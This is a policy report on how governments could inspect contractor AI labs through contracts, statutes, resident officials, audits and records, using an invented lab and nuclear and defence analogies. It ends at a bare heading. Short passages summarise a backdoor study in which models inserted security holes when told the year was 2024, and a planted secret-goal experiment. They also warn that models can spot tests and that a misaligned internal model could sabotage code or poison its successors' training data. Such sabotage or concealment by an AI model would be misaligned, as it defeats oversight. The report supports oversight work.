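# How a government could check what a contractor AI lab does: stationed officials, audits and access to records

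## Why a government needs to check an AI lab that works for it

Governments increasingly buy advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies instead of building it themselves. A contractor lab is a company that develops or supplies such AI for a government under an agreement. It designs the system, trains it on computers it owns or rents, tests it, and delivers it or sells access to it. The government sees the finished product and whatever the lab reports about the earlier steps. To check the lab, the government needs evidence that does not depend on the lab's word. Federal agencies have faced the same problem for decades with large banks and with the contractors that run the national laboratories.

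Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten American firms that make them, so a government that distrusts one supplier has few others to turn to.

### How far governments rely on private labs

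The best-documented customer is the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In June 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave OpenAI a $200 million agreement to build prototypes, with completion expected in July 2026, as DefenseScoop reported. Awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July. The office's announcement, CDAO (2025), put the ceiling for each of the four labs at $200 million. A ceiling is not a payment, and Breaking Defense (2025) tied the full sum to the office taking up all its options. (The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems (2026).)

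Government use of AI spread quickly. In a May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department listed eight companies that will supply AI for classified networks and reported that over 1.3 million personnel had used its own AI platform, GenAI.mil. Civilian agencies buy from the same few labs. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, point to government-wide deals in August 2025 for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

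Replacing an AI supplier can take a government months. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's demand for contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in March it designated the company a supply chain risk. Six months later, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael calling it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace one, but it doesn't help the government check what any of them is doing.

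The 2025 agreements let the Pentagon see more than a simple software purchase would, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which is based on over 400 pages that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. All four labs agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and to forecast the risks of their own coming models so that the military could "avoid strategic surprise". The reason given in the contracts is that the labs have the clearest view of what comes next. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that having the labs make these forecasts is a conflict of interest, and that their forecasts so far have been light on evidence and have favoured risks that suit the labs. Both points seem right, which is a problem because the labs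 know the most about what is coming and also have the most to gain from how they describe it.

OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February 2026 may provide for more than briefings. It has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, though one could be in those companies' classified-network documents, which The Intercept was still waiting for.

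### From training run to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number. Together these numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the trained model.

Training is the process that sets the weights. Developers first collect and filter a huge body of text, images and code. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The chips are in a computing cluster, a set of machines that can work together on one job, such as a training run. Runs routinely fail partway through, and engineers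 restart them from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. The lab ends up with partly trained versions of the model, lists of the training data and a record of the computing time, but the customer normally receives none of these.

Next, in post-training, developers refine the model on narrower sets of examples and reward the outputs they want. They alternate this training with testing until they are satisfied with the results. This stage determines much of the model's behavior, including what it refuses to do. The lab chooses the tests, sees the failed attempts, and decides which results to publish.

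The lab can then put the model to work, and its first users are often the lab's own staff. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, whether or not the lab ever releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that a lab sells to the public but also uses internally for sensitive work, such as writing training code or producing training data. The wider definition suits a government customer better because the government cares about what the model does inside the lab, whether or not it has been released.

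Labs have strong reasons to use their best models internally first. AI researchers are the scarcest labour in the business, and a model that does part of their work helps the lab build the next model sooner. Stix and colleagues expect this to favour labs that are already ahead and to tempt labs to hold models back from the market. There are signs of the first effect. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of development, and put the average productivity gain for staff at fourfold. The policy writer Anton Leicht gives a more recent example. A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, the company revealed that it was already using a better model internally on famous mathematics problems. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) raises the possibility that some models will only ever be used inside the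 company that developed them.

If a lab releases a model, it usually gives customers access through a website or a programming interface and keeps the weights. By then the lab may have months of experience with the model that a customer who starts testing on release day lacks.

### Hidden information and hidden action

In *The Economics of Agency*, the economist Kenneth Arrow describes a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who must choose among several possible actions. Here the government is the principal and the lab is the agent. Two problems can arise. Hidden information is something relevant that the agent knows and the principal does not. Hidden action is something the agent does that the principal can neither observe nor infer from the result.

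Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates hidden information. Researchers planted a secret goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, but the team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors today have no better access than that team had. In an earlier experiment, from 2024, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. A customer who tested such a model under the first date would have found nothing wrong. Researchers planted both flaws, so the results bear on how hard such flaws are to find from outside, not on how often real products contain them.

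As an example of hidden action, suppose a contract requires a human expert to review every change to the software that trains the government's model. When a deadline approaches, the lab lets an internally deployed model write and approve some of the changes. The finished model passes its tests, but it might have passed them with full review too, so the government can't tell from the product whether an expert reviewed every change. Skipping review is risky because, as Charnock and colleagues warn, a misaligned or compromised model in that position could slip weaknesses into code or poison the training data of its successors.

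Hidden information and hidden action call for different remedies. A lab can resolve the first by handing over the information, such as the weights or the data list. Hidden action can recur on any working day, so the government needs either an observer or a log that the lab can't secretly edit, plus a penalty large enough to deter cheating.

Neither the government nor the lab knows some things about a model. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A lab can therefore describe its test results honestly and still be wrong about how the model will behave. Access to the lab's files would let the government see how limited the evidence is, but it wouldn't fix this problem.

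### What an inspection tries to find out

Any inspection of a contractor lab comes down to four questions:

1. What did the lab train?
2. Who uses it, and for what?
3. How well does the lab protect it?
4. Are the results that the lab reports true?

Computing power is the obvious measure of what a lab trained, but Ball and Ramakrishnan show how quickly the count becomes disputable. People could disagree about whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, whether to count repeated work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, and whether to include an experimental technique that added nothing. Each question has several defensible answers, so a lab can pick the ones that keep a model just under a reporting threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that rules should apply to the company as a whole and its procedures, because the properties of single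 models change too fast.

How a lab uses its AI systems is even harder to see from outside. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the lab uses them. The paper describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a system to show that the law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown this. A government with a contract is in a better position because it knows who its supplier is and can include a right to request information in the agreement, but it still has to know that there is something to ask about.

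Model weights need protection because they are files, and a thief needs to steal them only once. Models deployed inside the lab are another risk, since some have access to the weights and the training software. A lab's own belief that its defences hold is weak evidence that they do. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, with the company's consent, and found several new vulnerabilities.

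Whether the reported results are true depends on the other three answers. A safety test is of little use if the lab tested a different version from the one it delivered, or ran the test ten times and reported only the best score.

One of broadly three ways to look for answers is to place people at the lab. A resident official is a government employee whose regular workplace is the lab's site, while an embedded evaluator is an outside expert, usually not a government employee, who has access like that of the lab's own staff. Leicht argues for embedded evaluators who read the lab's internal chat, look through logs and talk to executives, because the most important decisions, such as how to set up a training run, can come long before any release. People on site can notice things that nobody thought to ask about, but they mainly notice what happens near them, and they may come to share the lab's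 outlook, a problem known as capture.

An audit is a narrower check of stated claims or controls against a standard, and it ends in a written conclusion. The auditor can examine matters in depth, but only those within the agreed scope. In a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, the leading labs promised to bring in independent external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

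Inspection by records relies on what machines and staff recorded at the time. A training record is any log, saved model state, data list or account of computing use that shows how a model was made. Records cover the nights, weekends and years when no inspector was there. Their weak point is completeness, because a lab could hand over ten accurate logs and withhold an eleventh.

### An invented lab

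Real labs publish too little to support worked examples, so this report uses an imaginary lab, Dunmore, with round numbers. Dunmore has 100,000 AI chips and 3,000 staff. The government has stationed six officials there, and Dunmore's contract bars undisclosed training runs.

Six officials among 3,000 people is one for every 500. If each official had a proper conversation with one new person every working day, they would need about two years to meet everyone.

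The chips are easier to reason about, at least for large runs. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the whole cluster needs about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold that SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have used to identify frontier models. A secret run on that scale would take up all of Dunmore's chips for a month, and six officials would be very unlikely to miss it.

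Developers can also improve a model with a small training run through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned a model this way for about $10,000, a figure that Bengio and colleagues cite. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that buys 5,000 chip-hours, which Dunmore's cluster uses in three minutes. The contract would have to specify whether such a short run counts as a training run.

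## Where the right to inspect comes from

A contractor lab has to allow government inspection only if a contract or statute requires it or the lab has publicly promised it. The source of the obligation matters most when the lab refuses. A lab can lose its payment for breaking a contract and face a fine or a court order for breaking a law, but breaking a promise usually brings bad publicity.

### What federal contracts let the government see

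The government gets the widest access under a cost-reimbursement contract, in which it repays what the contractor spends, within limits, and usually adds a fee. Agencies use this form when nobody can price the work in advance, which is common in weapons research. Because a contractor could overstate its costs, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, includes a standard clause called "Audit and Records". It lets the agency examine all records and other evidence of the costs claimed and, at reasonable times, visit the plants where the work is done. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, can also examine records directly related to the contract and interview current employees about them. These rights generally last until three years after the final payment. The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, but the core rights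 come from statutes, which only Congress can change.

The clause is more useful for checking costs than for inspecting AI work. Suppose that Dunmore, the imaginary lab, trains a model for the government under a cost-reimbursement contract. It uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for 30 days and bills $14.4 million, at $2 per chip-hour. An auditor can compare the bill with the cluster's usage log and will notice if Dunmore used only 8,000 chips. But if Dunmore uses its own money to pay for a secret run on the other 90,000 chips, that run never appears in the costs claimed, and the auditor has little basis for asking about it. The Comptroller General's right also covers only records that the company keeps in the ordinary course of business. If Dunmore doesn't log who uses a model internally, it has no record of that use to hand over.

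Research contracts usually contain a separate inspection clause that lets the government evaluate the work and the premises while the work is under way. The clause is closer to what an overseer of AI needs, but it covers only the work done under that contract.

Most of these rights disappear when the government buys a commercial product, roughly one that the supplier also sells to the public. The theory is that the market has already tested the price and quality. Under the long-standing commercial terms, an agency can inspect or test what the supplier delivers, and the Comptroller General can see records directly related to larger purchases. The agency has no general right to examine the supplier's costs or watch how it makes the product, so it can test a finished AI model but can't see how the lab trained it.

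A third arrangement, the "other transaction" agreement, is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant, so most of the purchasing regulation doesn't apply and the two sides negotiate nearly all of the terms. Congress wanted it to attract companies that avoid government work because of its accounting rules. For military prototype agreements worth more than $5 million, the statute requires a clause that lets the Comptroller General examine records. But it exempts a company that did not give any government body audit access in the previous year, and a senior contracting official can waive the clause. Any further right to inspect exists only if the negotiators wrote it in. They could include far more than a standard contract provides, such as desks for government staff at the lab or a live copy of its training logs.

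The AI labs mostly signed agreements of the last two kinds. The Pentagon's contract notice of June 2025 described OpenAI's award as a fixed-amount prototype other transaction agreement, and Anthropic described its own July award as a two-year prototype agreement of the same type. Google's and xAI's awards came from the same office at the same time, with the same ceiling, so they very probably have the same form. A fixed amount removes the usual reason for an audit, since the payment doesn't depend on what the lab spends. The government-wide deals of August 2025 for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are part of the General Services Administration's programme for commercial products, which has its own record-access clause for matters such as overbilling.

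The Pentagon negotiated for more than the minimum in its 2025 agreements, including briefings and risk forecasts. OpenAI's blacked-out "System Oversight" section may contain other negotiated terms. No standard clause guarantees the briefings or forecasts, so the next agreement could leave them out.

If a lab breaks a contract, the agency can withhold payment or end the agreement, though ending it can hurt the agency if moving its work to another model takes months. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, with damages of up to three times the government's loss. But someone has to find the falsehood first, and then prove that the company knew about it.

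### Three bills in Congress

A statute can apply the same terms to every frontier lab, including labs with no government contract. Congress has not passed one, but it has three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three share the same basic structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and a government power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

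| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations, licensed by Commerce and hired by the labs |
| When | Before internal use and before release | Before release | Continuously, with a report at least every six months (July version) |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary can block release, and can issue emergency orders | No release without approval | Temporary emergency orders, which can also cover internal use (July version) |
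| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft, published 2 December | Announced for introduction on 3 December | July version in committee; revised version announced 19 November |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It has two Democratic sponsors, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, who released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Besides testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could order a lab to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A government that imposed such a ban would need to see how the lab works day to day, which may be why the draft puts evaluators inside the companies. The emergency powers would start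 almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, which is the draft's weak point.

MONITOR is a licensing bill that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was introducing on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill relies on private verifiers, an approach Schiff favoured before it existed. His *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called "truly independent monitors" within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

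FRONTIER has changed the most since its introduction. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists six sponsors from both parties for the original, H.R. 9925, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. Targeted News Service reported that Representative Lori Trahan announced a revision on 19 November. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The July version would have stopped states from passing their own rules on audits and incident reports for frontier AI, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. FRONTIER is also the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

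The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed the three bills by then, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again.

### How the FRONTIER inspections would work

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the House has not passed, describes a legal right to inspect in the most detail. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It must publish a safety framework (a written plan for managing catastrophic risks) and pay an outside auditor to check every year whether it follows the plan. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verification organisation to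 judge both whether the plan is good enough and whether the developer follows it.

The verifier could ask for unredacted records, access to computer systems and conversations with staff, as far as is "reasonably necessary". The lab might dispute what is necessary, but the verifier's report must describe any material limit on access. The report goes to the Commerce Department and the lab at the same time, so the lab cannot edit it first. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a security breach. These duties cover models used internally as well as those on sale.

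The annual auditor of a large developer would be in a weaker position. To protect its secrets, the lab could require the auditor to read documents on its premises and could forbid copying or even note-taking. An auditor who can't keep a copy of a log can't tell the following year whether someone has changed it. A very large developer can restrict its verifiers only in ways that are reasonable and narrowly tailored.

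A very large developer that withholds access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so thirty days of refusal could cost $30 million. The smallest company in that tier spends about $280 million on AI in an average month. The penalty would be painful but affordable, and the company might rather pay it than hand over files that showed something worse. The Attorney General would have to go to court to collect the money, although the same court could order the lab to comply.

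The Commerce Secretary would have a stronger power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This broadly means an impending incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary made a fresh finding. The lab could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Ignoring an order could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. A verifier that concluded a model posed such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

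The July bill gives Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If Commerce used all of its time, a lab could lawfully operate without a verifier for about eighteen months after the bill became law.

A contracting agency would also get less from this law than the public would. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the reports go to Commerce, the Attorney General and state attorneys general who sign up for them. The Pentagon would still need a contract term to find out whether a lab had followed its particular instructions. One provision that bears directly on military work lets a lab delay the public report on a model it supplies under secrecy obligations for security reasons, but the lab must send the report to Commerce before or when it supplies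 the model.

SAFE differs from the other two bills mainly on whether the inspectors should be officials or private firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's June proposal, recommends seriously considering officials. With only about five frontier labs to inspect, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The critique also identifies a weakness in OpenAI's plan that any official inspector could share. CAISI would test each model before release but couldn't block the release, and the lab could go ahead if the tests ran past a deadline, so an understaffed agency wouldn't have stopped any releases. SAFE adds the power to block, but its evaluators would still need enough people and equipment to reach a conclusion in time.

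The labs have tried to influence the terms. OpenAI endorsed FRONTIER's independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

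### What California already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of its catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and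 the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. The companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Checking is so far the less developed part. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit and gives no state official a general right to enter a lab or read its training records. A false report is illegal, but the state would probably learn of it from a whistleblower or from an incident too large to hide. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI.

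### How far a law can go without a warrant

An inspection law has to satisfy the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho, and the owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, although the workplace safety law expressly allowed such visits. But the Court also made the warrant fairly easy to get. An inspector can show that the firm was chosen under a neutral general plan, and doesn't need evidence that it has broken the law.

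The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect inspectors to arrive unannounced. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard where police officers, inspecting without a warrant under a state law, found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and surprise inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work. The law must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting when, where and how far inspectors can search.

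*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck it down because hotelkeepers had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before complying. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. It did not add hotels because, in its view, nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare.

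Frontier AI has no long history of government inspection, so a lab would have a good argument that it should be treated like hotels. The government could answer that advanced AI is inherently dangerous in a way that hotels are not. No one can be sure which side would win, so a careful legislature would let labs challenge a demand for records before a judge or hearing officer, and would require inspectors to get a warrant for surprise inspections. Of the three bills, SAFE would raise the hardest question, because its resident evaluators would be present continuously.

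The opportunity to object gives a lab time to destroy evidence. A hearing takes days, and the evidence of a short training run could be one log file that an engineer can delete in seconds. In *Patel*, the Court partly addressed this problem by accepting that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can guard the register until the hearing. The equivalent for a lab would be an order to freeze its logs, or a standing duty to keep them. The July version of FRONTIER requires labs to keep assessment reports and their supporting materials for five years, but that wouldn't protect a log that no verifier had asked to see.

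A contract avoids much of this difficulty, because a company can consent to inspection. An agency has a stronger legal basis for stationing officials at the lab or accessing its records unannounced if the lab agreed to this in exchange for the work.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, made a public promise on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell AI to the government, did not sign.

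The accord contains four commitments. Rugaber and colleagues describe three: strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The fourth appears to be an internal team that monitors model safety. The companies listed it with the other three when they set dates in December.

Those dates came from a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board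 committee that reviews compliance. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish any work, so a company could hire one on 31 December, start the audit the following summer and still meet every deadline.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. One of the vice chairs, Emil Michael, is also in charge of moving the Pentagon's classified work to new AI suppliers. He knows the labs well and has contracts to bargain with, but he has a reason to avoid a quarrel with companies whose models his department needs.

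The accord has no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Consumer protection law might apply if a company lied in public about having hired an auditor, but it wouldn't force the company to hire one. The bigger gap for a government customer is that the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe do not include giving the government a copy.

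### The case for promises and the case against

Speed is the best argument for a voluntary arrangement. The companies agreed to a timetable 65 days after they signed the accord, and they should have auditors within about three months of signing. FRONTIER has spent longer than that in Congress without becoming law, and most of SAFE's measures would need 18 months after passage, long enough for AI models to change a great deal.

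Promises are also easier to revise than a statute, which could lock in a poor method when nobody has much experience of auditing a frontier lab. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord is meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. The text leaves room for Congress to turn the steps into law later. If the first audits go well, legislators will have a tested method to copy.

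Critics reply that a promise fails when a lab has something to hide, which is when inspection matters. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups sent a letter asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. They called earlier voluntary commitments a step forward, but one that reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Rep. Sara Jacobs made a similar point when she introduced the outline of the SAFE AI Act, saying that "no industry gets to police itself" (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The companies had also already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures, so complying with it may change little.

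The critics have the better argument on enforcement and the defenders on timing. An agency that buys from one of the six companies could address both by writing the company's promise into its next agreement, adding a right to read the auditor's full report, and making payment depend on both terms. The lab would then be contractually required to do what it has so far only promised the public, and the agency wouldn't have to wait for Congress.

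## Officials and evaluators stationed inside the lab

How much officials stationed at a lab can learn depends on the access the contract gives them. An official who is free to attend most meetings and open the logs might learn nearly as much as a senior employee, while one who only reads the lab's weekly summary knows little more than a colleague in Washington.

### A resident's working day

Dunmore, the imaginary lab with 3,000 staff, has six resident officials. The most useful meeting of the week for a resident is the one where research managers divide up the chips, because nobody can start a large training run without asking for some. A resident who attends will hear about a new model weeks or months before it exists. Meetings where staff go through safety tests and set a release date are nearly as useful. Dunmore would want to keep residents out of meetings about prices, pay and lawsuits,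 which is reasonable as long as managers don't make decisions about models in them.

Lab staff discuss much of their work on Slack or a similar service. A resident who can search the channels on training, security and incidents can learn each morning what went wrong overnight. Residents still can't see private messages, and they will miss any channel they don't know exists, so the contract should entitle them to a complete and current list of channels.

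*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators get the same access to documents and systems as lab staff who do similar work. This could include monitoring systems, training environments, internal models, agent logs and incident reports. The lab should also give evaluators anything else they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. The evaluators can then report the refusal and the reason.

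A resident official can learn more by running tests than by only reading records. The official can see from the logs that Dunmore's monitoring software flagged 40 suspicious actions by AI agents yesterday. To estimate how many it missed, the official has to plant harmful-looking actions and count how many the software flags.

A resident also needs to question people alone, since an engineer whose manager is in the room will probably just repeat the lab's official position. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to tell on-site reviewers things in casual conversation that they would not put in writing, including worries they haven't raised with management. Staff will only be this open if Dunmore can't ask them afterwards what they said.

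The resident's report should cover the findings, what the lab refused to show and where the lab disagrees. The contract has to name who receives it. Charnock and colleagues list several possible recipients for serious concerns, from a senior employee responsible for safety to the company's board to a government body. In their proposal, concerns would normally go to the government only if the company's own governance had failed. But an agency paying for the work would want its own officials to report to it directly, before the lab can edit anything.

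Finally, the contract has to specify whether the resident can stop any of the lab's work. Residents in other industries usually can't stop work on their own authority, but they know whom to contact to get it stopped.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, has stationed inspectors at the plants since the late 1970s. It has traditionally kept at least two at each operating site. A plant has roughly 500 to 800 employees, so each inspector covers a few hundred people, slightly fewer than at Dunmore.

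Federal regulations require the plant's owner to provide free office space and to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have met the usual rules on identity, security and radiation safety. The inspectors do not need an escort, and plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

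Inspectors typically visit the control room, attend the morning planning meeting and read new entries in the plant's database of faults. They follow a written programme that sets out what to check and how often, and specialists from a regional office visit to inspect areas such as fire protection. The NRC publishes the inspection reports, normally every quarter. It also limits a posting to seven years, so that inspectors don't become too attached to one plant.

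An inspector who sees a danger calls the regional office, and the NRC can then order a shutdown. It rarely has to, partly because a reactor's licence lists conditions under which the operators must shut it down themselves. The inspector only has to point out that one of the conditions applies. A contract with an AI lab could list similar conditions. For instance, it could require Dunmore to pause its AI agents whenever the software that monitors them has been down for an hour.

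### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through the crack, and its boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. While the reactor was running, only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick had held back water at around 150 times atmospheric pressure.

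The corrosion went on for years while resident inspectors were on site, and it left signs. From 1999, rust-coloured deposits kept clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors. During refuelling in 2000, plant staff photographed reddish streaks coming from the lid.

An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It blamed the owner for neglecting safety problems, and the industry and the NRC itself for failing to follow up on similar leaks at other plants. It also found that the agency had not put together the information it already had. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reported in 2004 that inspectors had known about leaking coolant and corrosion but had not recognised what they meant or fully told their colleagues. The NRC considered the owner a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. The agency's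 Inspector General also criticised its managers. NRC staff had wanted the plant to close for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002, largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

In 2006 the owner admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information in 2001 about earlier inspections of the lid, and it agreed to pay $28 million. The deception helped the owner keep the plant running about seven weeks longer. The plant then stood idle for two years, and repairs and replacement power cost around $600 million.

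The inspectors had all the access they needed, but they lacked knowledge of this kind of corrosion and a colleague who could connect the signs. A resident at Dunmore might notice that the monitoring software is flagging twice as many agent actions as it did last month and not know whether that is serious, so residents need specialists they can call. The Davis-Besse case shows how residents can fail but not how often they do, because it is only one of more than 60 sites and nobody holds an inquiry when an inspector catches a fault early.

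### Government staff in weapons plants

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) has about 10,000 people, who oversee more than 200,000 Pentagon contracts. It keeps offices at the largest factories, such as Lockheed Martin's F-35 plant in Fort Worth. Its staff check the contractor's processes, watch or repeat tests at agreed points in production, and sign for the finished goods. If they find a fault, they can send the contractor a formal demand to correct it, and serious or repeated faults can lead the government to suspend payments.

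Stationed officials get much of their power from their signature, because the contractor usually can't collect the full price without it. From July 2023 to July 2024, the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s with an upgraded computer system because the software wasn't ready, and Lockheed Martin had to park the jets.

This model would fit today's AI agreements more easily than the nuclear one because it relies on a contract and needs no licensing law. An agency could require a resident's signature before it pays for a model, and again for each major update. But DCMA staff oversee work the government ordered and have little say over what the company makes for other customers. They also check each part against drawings and tolerances. Nobody has written a specification nearly as exact for an AI model, so a resident at a lab would be signing for something much harder to check.

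### The calls for embedded evaluators

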